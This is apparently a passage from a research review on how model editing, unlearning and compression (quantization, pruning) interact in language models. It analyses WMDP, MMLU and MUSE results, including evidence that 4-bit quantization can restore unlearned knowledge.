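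Prompts did at least as well as LoRA. On the 3-bit Llama 7B, average accuracy over nine tasks was 57.55% without repair, 58.06% with the best LoRA setting and 58.79% with a method that selects among several trained prompts. On world-knowledge tasks, the prompts gained 1.6 points and LoRA gained 0.2. Hoang and colleagues take this as strong support for displacement.

That conclusion seems too strong. The gains average about one point for quantization and 0.37 points for pruning, so they are little evidence about knowledge that neither repair brought back. LoRA was also trained on general text from the web or Wikipedia, which might not contain the facts the model had lost, so its failure to beat prompts doesn't rule out erasure. And the study concerns facts from pretraining, which may be stored more redundantly than a fact an editor inserted with one small weight change.

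Fine-tuning reaches 0.96 on a model with 45% of its weights already removed, so a lack of room in the pruned network doesn't explain why edits made before pruning are lost. When editing comes first, the network loses the particular arrangement of weights that encoded the edits. A direct test could show whether a prompt can still bring out the new answer.

The answer may also depend on how severe the compression is. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, distinguish two ways quantized models fail, and suggest that fixing the second, collapse, requires rebuilding parts of the model rather than just compensating for errors. At 2 bits, edit success drops to almost nothing whatever the method or order, and MMLU accuracy falls to about the level of guessing, so the damage extends well beyond the edits.

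### Do the scores overstate edit success?

Edit success scores may be too high even before compression. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticizes two common scoring practices. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer while it predicts each next one, so a model that gets the first word wrong can still earn credit for the rest. The other is cutting off the response at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors the model would have added after that point.

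They compared this style of scoring with a more realistic test, in which the model receives a task instruction, writes its own answer and stops by itself, and another language model judges the result. On zsRE with Llama-3 8B, fine-tuning's score fell from 1.000 to 0.706 and MEMIT's from 0.982 to 0.803. Letting the model stop by itself had an especially large effect. In a separate comparison on their own question set, without task instructions, it lowered fine-tuning's score from 1.000 to 0.202, because edited models tended to repeat themselves or continue with irrelevant or false statements.

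The criticism probably applies to the compression results too, at least in part. Kolbeinsson and colleagues describe their scoring in two ways. One, based on the most likely tokens, resembles teacher forcing. The other uses a generated response of up to 40 tokens and compares sets of tokens, so repetition would not lower the score, but irrelevant additions would lower it sharply. A three-token answer inside a response with 30 different tokens would score only 0.18. Averages of 0.99 and 1.00 would therefore require models that almost never added irrelevant text, unlike the models that Yang and colleagues tested.

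Comparisons between editors depend most on how edits are scored. Fine-tuning beats MEMIT under the usual scoring but loses to it under the realistic test, so fine-tuning's strong results after pruning may be partly due to the scoring. Comparisons between editing first and compressing first, with the same editor, should be more reliable, provided that compression doesn't change how much irrelevant text the model generates. The absolute scores are probably too high.

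### Later tests with quantized models

More recent work has mostly looked at editing models that are already quantized. In *CACHE-UK*, Lakra and Feng (2026) edited financial facts in a 4-bit model with 3 billion parameters. All five editors had edit success near 100%, but on paraphrased questions MEMIT scored only 12%, and their own method scored highest at 28%. By comparison, Kolbeinsson and colleagues report generalization scores of 0.69 for MEMIT after 4-bit GPTQ and 0.89 after 4-bit AWQ.

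Quantization may not be the main reason for the difference. Lakra and Feng report no full-precision control, their figures come from a single run, and they had to adapt existing editors to their quantized model. They also made edits one after another, whereas the composition experiments applied 50 at once. Sequential editing can ruin a model even without quantization. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT's success on full-precision Llama-3 8B fell to zero after 1,000 single edits.

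*MobiEdit* (2025), a system for editing models on phones, avoids some of the risk by leaving part of the model unquantized. It stores most weights as 8- or 16-bit integers but keeps the edited layer and the one before it in floating point, on the grounds that even minor quantization errors there can significantly reduce editing accuracy.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about re-quantizing. Its method teaches a 4-bit model new facts through changes so small that every weight would still round to its old 4-bit value. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this raised recall on 507 test questions from 1.6% to 93.3%. The aim was to let developers add knowledge without altering the released 4-bit file. The small changes must be kept at higher precision, because rounding the updated weights to 4 bits again restores the original file and its 1.6% recall.

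## Does unlearning survive compression and editing, and what order works best for all three?

Compressing a model might make later unlearning harder, or it might bring back knowledge the model had already unlearned. Kolbeinsson and colleagues summarize both effects as compression hindering unlearning, but their results on Llama-3 8B differ sharply between the two. The table gives WMDP accuracy, where lower is better and 0.25 is chance. The score before each slash is for unlearning first, and the score after it is for compressing first.

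| Compression | No unlearning | RMU | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.28 | 0.24 / 0.26 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.56 | 0.27 / 0.45 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.57 | 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.24 / 0.24 |
| SparseGPT, 25% | 0.56 | 0.28 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.50 |
| SparseGPT, 45% | 0.51 | 0.27 / 0.31 | 0.28 / 0.25 |
| Wanda, 25% | 0.56 | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.35 / 0.52 |
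| Wanda, 45% | 0.50 | 0.29 / 0.39 | 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Wanda, 55% | 0.36 | 0.27 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.39 |

### Is a compressed model harder to make forget?

How well RMU works with compression depends on the compression method. RMU lowers the original model's score to 0.29, but if the model has already been quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ, RMU lowers it only to 0.45. 4-bit AWQ doesn't cause this problem, since RMU still lowers the score to 0.27 after it. Wanda makes RMU less effective as sparsity rises, and at 55% sparsity the score is 0.36 with or without RMU.

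Where RMU removed less knowledge, it also did less damage to general performance. MMLU accuracy is 0.58 when 4-bit GPTQ comes first, compared with 0.53 when RMU comes first. With 45% Wanda first, it is 0.52, the same as without unlearning, compared with 0.48 in the other order. We would expect both less removal and less damage if RMU had changed the compressed models too little.

The choice of settings could explain this. The paper describes one search for RMU settings, on Llama-3 8B, and doesn't mention repeating it for compressed models. RMU is very sensitive to its settings, so ones that suit the original model could easily be too weak for a compressed copy. The results therefore show only that RMU's settings don't always carry over to compressed models. A new search on the 4-bit GPTQ model would be the obvious way to test whether compression itself makes unlearning harder.

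The GPTQ comparison is also questionable because the 4-bit model's perplexity falls from an oddly high 9.97 to 6.35 after RMU is applied. Neither unlearning nor a second rounding should make a model better at predicting text, so the runs may have used different GPTQ settings.

The two gradient methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference, are too erratic to help much. Quantizing to 8 bits with AWQ leaves the model almost unchanged, yet gradient ascent brings WMDP accuracy to 0.28 on the 8-bit model and 0.46 on the original. MMLU accuracy is also much lower on the 8-bit model (0.37 against 0.50), so most of the apparent forgetting is general damage. Gradient difference leaves MMLU accuracy at 0.52 on its own, 0.58 after SparseGPT removes a quarter of the weights, and 0.35 after 8-bit quantization with either quantizer. These swings are hard to reconcile with the team's report that repeated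 unlearning runs varied by half a percentage point.

### Does compression bring the knowledge back?

RMU's unlearning survives every compressor in the table. At 4 bits, WMDP accuracy stays between 0.27 and 0.29, and even at 3 bits it is 0.26 with GPTQ and 0.27 with AWQ.

Gradient difference does much worse under Wanda. WMDP accuracy climbs from 0.26 to 0.35 at 25% sparsity, 0.38 at 35% and 0.46 at 45%. Pruning to 45% without any unlearning gives 0.50, so at that sparsity Wanda has undone most of the forgetting. The steady rise makes this result more believable than the other gradient-difference results. SparseGPT at 45% leaves the score at 0.28, possibly because it adjusts the surviving weights to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, whereas Wanda only deletes weights, but nobody has tested this.

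Quantization can have the same effect. The best-known evidence is *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used the MUSE benchmark, where the goal is to make models forget the Harry Potter novels or BBC news articles they were fine-tuned on. The researchers tested gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, a gentler relative that treats the unwanted text as a bad answer to avoid. They ran each method alone and with two kinds of protection for other knowledge. They then rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits and measured, among other things, how closely the model could continue passages from the forgotten text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

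Gradient ascent with one kind of protection for the model's other knowledge cut the Harry Potter score from 99.8 to 13.0, slightly below the 14.3 of a model that had never trained on the novels. The score was 12.4 at 8 bits but rose to 75.6 at 4 bits, close to the 85.3 of a 4-bit model that had never unlearned anything. Across the methods with protection, Zhang and colleagues report that models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Using GPTQ or AWQ instead of simple rounding made almost no difference. Gradient ascent without protection stayed at zero, but that model couldn't answer the benchmark's other questions either.

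### Why rounding can undo unlearning

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how small the weight changes are. Unlearning methods use small learning rates to preserve the rest of the model, typically $10^{-5}$ or less, compared with $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for the original training of Llama-3 8B. The unlearned weights are then so close to the original ones that quantization rounds both to the same values.

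Suppose a group of weights runs from −0.08 to 0.08. Four-bit quantization divides this range of 0.16 into 16 steps, each 0.01 wide. If unlearning moves a weight by 0.001, the change survives only if the weight started within 0.001 of the edge it is moving toward, which happens about one time in ten. Eight bits give 256 steps of 0.000625, so the same change always survives. In general, a change $\delta$ smaller than the step width $\Delta$ survives with a probability of about $|\delta|/\Delta$, if the original weights are spread evenly within the steps.

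Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured how much the weights changed when a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model unlearned news articles. About 83% of the weights didn't change, and the average change was 0.00003. At 4 bits, at least 99.94% of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning. At 8 bits, the precision at which Zhang and colleagues found forgetting intact, 99% still did. A difference in one weight in a hundred may therefore be enough to preserve forgetting, and the share of matching weights alone can't predict whether it survives. The 4-bit and 8-bit percentages are probably also too high, because Mishra and Mehreen used one scale for a whole matrix or model, while practical quantizers use a separate scale for each small group of weights.

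Rounding may also make the order matter. A weight already rounded to 4 bits is exactly one of the 16 values. If the model is rounded again on the same scale, a later change has to exceed half a step, 0.005 in the example, to have any effect, so the one-in-ten chance drops to zero. This could explain why RMU works so poorly after 4-bit GPTQ, since Kolbeinsson and colleagues say they recompress after unlearning. By the same reasoning, AWQ should have this problem too. It doesn't, but the editing results already raised doubts about whether the AWQ models were compressed a second time.

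It is less clear why RMU's forgetting survives 4-bit quantization in the usual order. RMU may make larger changes to fewer weights, but the paper doesn't report the size of those changes. The tests also differ, since reciting a novel requires more exact memory than picking one of four answers. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) tests gradient-based methods on the biology part of WMDP with Llama-3.1 8B. After 4-bit quantization, accuracy rose by 0.06 to 0.07 with each of these methods, so knowledge also returns on WMDP, though far less than on MUSE.

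### Attempts to make forgetting survive 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to make unlearning's changes to the model larger, and confined training to the parts most involved in the unwanted text. In the Harry Potter example, this lowered the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4. It also lowered the score for related knowledge the model was supposed to keep, from 51.3 to 35.5, and the team found the method very sensitive to its settings.

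Later methods control the weight changes more carefully. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates them in LoRA adapters, which raised the 4-bit score for retained knowledge from 50.17 to 58.10 in one Harry Potter test. *Forgetting That Sticks* sets a minimum size for each weight change. With its method, 4-bit quantization lowered WMDP accuracy by a further 0.04, and MMLU stayed within 0.03 of the original model. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights that can shift slightly without bringing back the forgotten text, so that rounding them does little harm.

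Mishra and Mehreen add a penalty whenever the unlearned model's output scores are too close to the original model's. They claim in their abstract that this preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but their results don't support the claim. On news articles, the ordinary method scored 24.4 for verbatim recall at 4 bits. Ten versions with the penalty scored between 24.2 and 37.0, and only one beat the ordinary method. A 4-bit model with no unlearning scored 36.2. The idea itself may be flawed, because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in output and still vanish when each weight is rounded.

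Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much stronger results in *KUDA*. Like RMU, their method works on internal activations. It turns the activations for unwanted text away from their original direction and removes the parts of each update that would disturb other text. Quantizing the models to 4 bits lowered WMDP accuracy from 28.0% to 27.5% on Zephyr 7B, from 26.3% to 25.2% on Llama-3.1 8B, and from 27.1% to 25.6% on Qwen3 8B. Forgetting also held on MUSE.

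Among the three models tested on WMDP, general performance fell most on Llama-3.1 8B, where 4-bit quantization lowered MMLU from 60.6% to 52.9%. Fang and colleagues suggest that quantization usually has this effect, but they give no 4-bit score for the original model. In the composition experiments, the similar Llama-3 8B lost only about 2 points at 4 bits. Fang and colleagues also don't quantize a model unlearned with RMU for comparison. Since RMU's forgetting survived 4-bit quantization in the composition experiments, it is hard to tell how much of their method's robustness comes from anything new in its design.

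Results differ on how well unlearning survives quantization. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven methods on the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B and found that none combined strong forgetting, high general performance and robustness to 4-bit rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a milder loss of forgetting. On news articles, 4-bit rounding raised the method's verbatim score from 1.1 to 5.8 and its score on questions about the forgotten articles from 19.4 to 28.8, but both remained below those of a 4-bit model that had never trained on the articles. *RA²* (2026) finds little change on WMDP at either 8 or 4 bits. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) nevertheless describes many unlearning methods as vulnerable to quantization, so a developer can't assume that a method is safe without testing the quantized model.

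### Can a model be edited and made to forget?

With RMU, editing and unlearning hardly interfere with each other, even though both change the knowledge reflected in a model's outputs. In this table, the score before each slash is for editing first, and the score after it is for unlearning first.

| Pair | Edit success | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and RMU | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.56 / 0.57 |
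| MEMIT and RMU | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
| LoRA and RMU | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.52 / 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning and gradient difference | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.41 / 0.59 |
| MEMIT and gradient difference | 0.53 / 0.93 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.36 / 0.58 |
| LoRA and gradient difference | 0.44 / 1.00 | 0.30 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.59 |

Gradient difference destroys at least about half of the edits made before it, and gradient ascent destroys all of them. Part of RMU's advantage may come from the frozen copy of the model that it uses to protect harmless text. If editing comes first, that copy already contains the edits.

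Making the edits after gradient difference solves the problem for fine-tuning and MEMIT. LoRA edits also succeed, but they return WMDP accuracy to 0.54, close to the 0.56 of a model with LoRA edits and no unlearning. The edits were ordinary factual questions, so they can't have retaught the model the hazardous material on biology and hacking. Much of it must still have been in the weights. This contradicts Kolbeinsson and colleagues' general statement that, gradient ascent aside, editing doesn't disrupt forgetting. The hazardous-knowledge test is worth rerunning after an unlearned model is edited with LoRA.

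MEMIT and RMU might get along only because they change different layers, 4 to 8 for MEMIT and 3 for RMU. The team therefore ran both methods on the same layers. The difference in edit success between the two orders fell from 0.01 to 0.00, and the better order's WMDP accuracy improved from 0.29 to 0.27, at a cost of 2 points on MMLU. (The text describes a slight increase in order sensitivity, but the published figures show none on any measure.)

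Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that the two methods combine well because each is precise. The test rules out separate layers as the main explanation for this pair, but the edits and the hazardous questions also concerned different subjects. A harder test of precision would be to edit a fact within the unlearned subject, such as by correcting a claim about a virus, but the experiments don't include this.

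### Which order works best for all three?

The team also applied Wanda (at 25% sparsity), MEMIT and RMU one after another, in all six orders, to both the base Llama-3 8B and its instruction-tuned version. Each cell gives the base model's score first and the instruction-tuned model's second, in percent.

| Order | Edit success | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, RMU, MEMIT | 99.2 / 86.7 | 30.8 / 31.5 | 56.4 / 57.6 |
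| Wanda, MEMIT, RMU | 95.9 / 99.1 | 31.3 / 34.7 | 55.2 / 59.1 |
| MEMIT, Wanda, RMU | 99.5 / 94.6 | 27.6 / 27.0 | 54.6 / 54.3 |
| MEMIT, RMU, Wanda | 99.5 / 91.5 | 28.0 / 27.4 | 54.2 / 54.6 |
| RMU, Wanda, MEMIT | 93.0 / 86.0 | 28.2 / 26.4 | 53.9 / 53.8 |
| RMU, MEMIT, Wanda | 94.7 / 74.8 | 28.2 / 26.3 | 54.3 / 54.5 |

Kolbeinsson and colleagues advise compressing first, then unlearning, then editing, and they call this consistent with their results for pairs. This order agrees with their advice to prune before editing but conflicts with their advice to unlearn before compressing. When they combined RMU unlearning and Wanda pruning without editing, unlearning first gave lower (better) WMDP accuracy on both models, at 28.5% against 31.9% on the base model and 26.8% against 31.8% on the instruction-tuned one.

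Results for the six orders show the drawback of the recommended sequence. Starting with Wanda gives the highest MMLU scores on both models but also the weakest forgetting. On the instruction-tuned model, the two orders that start with Wanda score about 3 to 5 points higher on MMLU than the others, but their WMDP accuracy is also about 4 to 8 points higher. This resembles the pattern with pairs, where RMU did less damage because it removed less. Starting with RMU gives strong forgetting but fewer successful edits, especially on the instruction-tuned model, where edit success falls to 74.8% in one order.

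Starting with MEMIT looks better than the paper's advice suggests. The order MEMIT, Wanda, RMU has the lowest WMDP accuracy on the base model and ties for the highest edit success. On the instruction-tuned model, its WMDP accuracy is within a point of the lowest, and its edit success of 94.6% is second only to the 99.1% for Wanda, MEMIT, RMU. That 99.1% may be a copying error, because it and the accompanying score on rephrased questions match the scores for Wanda and MEMIT without RMU to two decimal places. The recommended order, which edits last, reaches only 86.7% edit success on this model, so editing last doesn't reliably protect edits.

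The evidence is too thin to replace one universal order with another. MEMIT's scores on nearly identical models differed by up to 9 points, which is more than the whole spread in edit success on the base model. The WMDP results are also puzzling, because RMU forgets as well in the order MEMIT, Wanda, RMU as it does when it comes before Wanda. If pruning made a model harder to unlearn, that order should do worse too.

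These tests also cover only mild pruning, so they can't support a general rule to compress early. With 4-bit GPTQ, compressing second works better when only two interventions are combined. WMDP accuracy is 0.45 when quantization comes before RMU and 0.27 when RMU comes first, and more edits survive with all three editors when editing comes before GPTQ.
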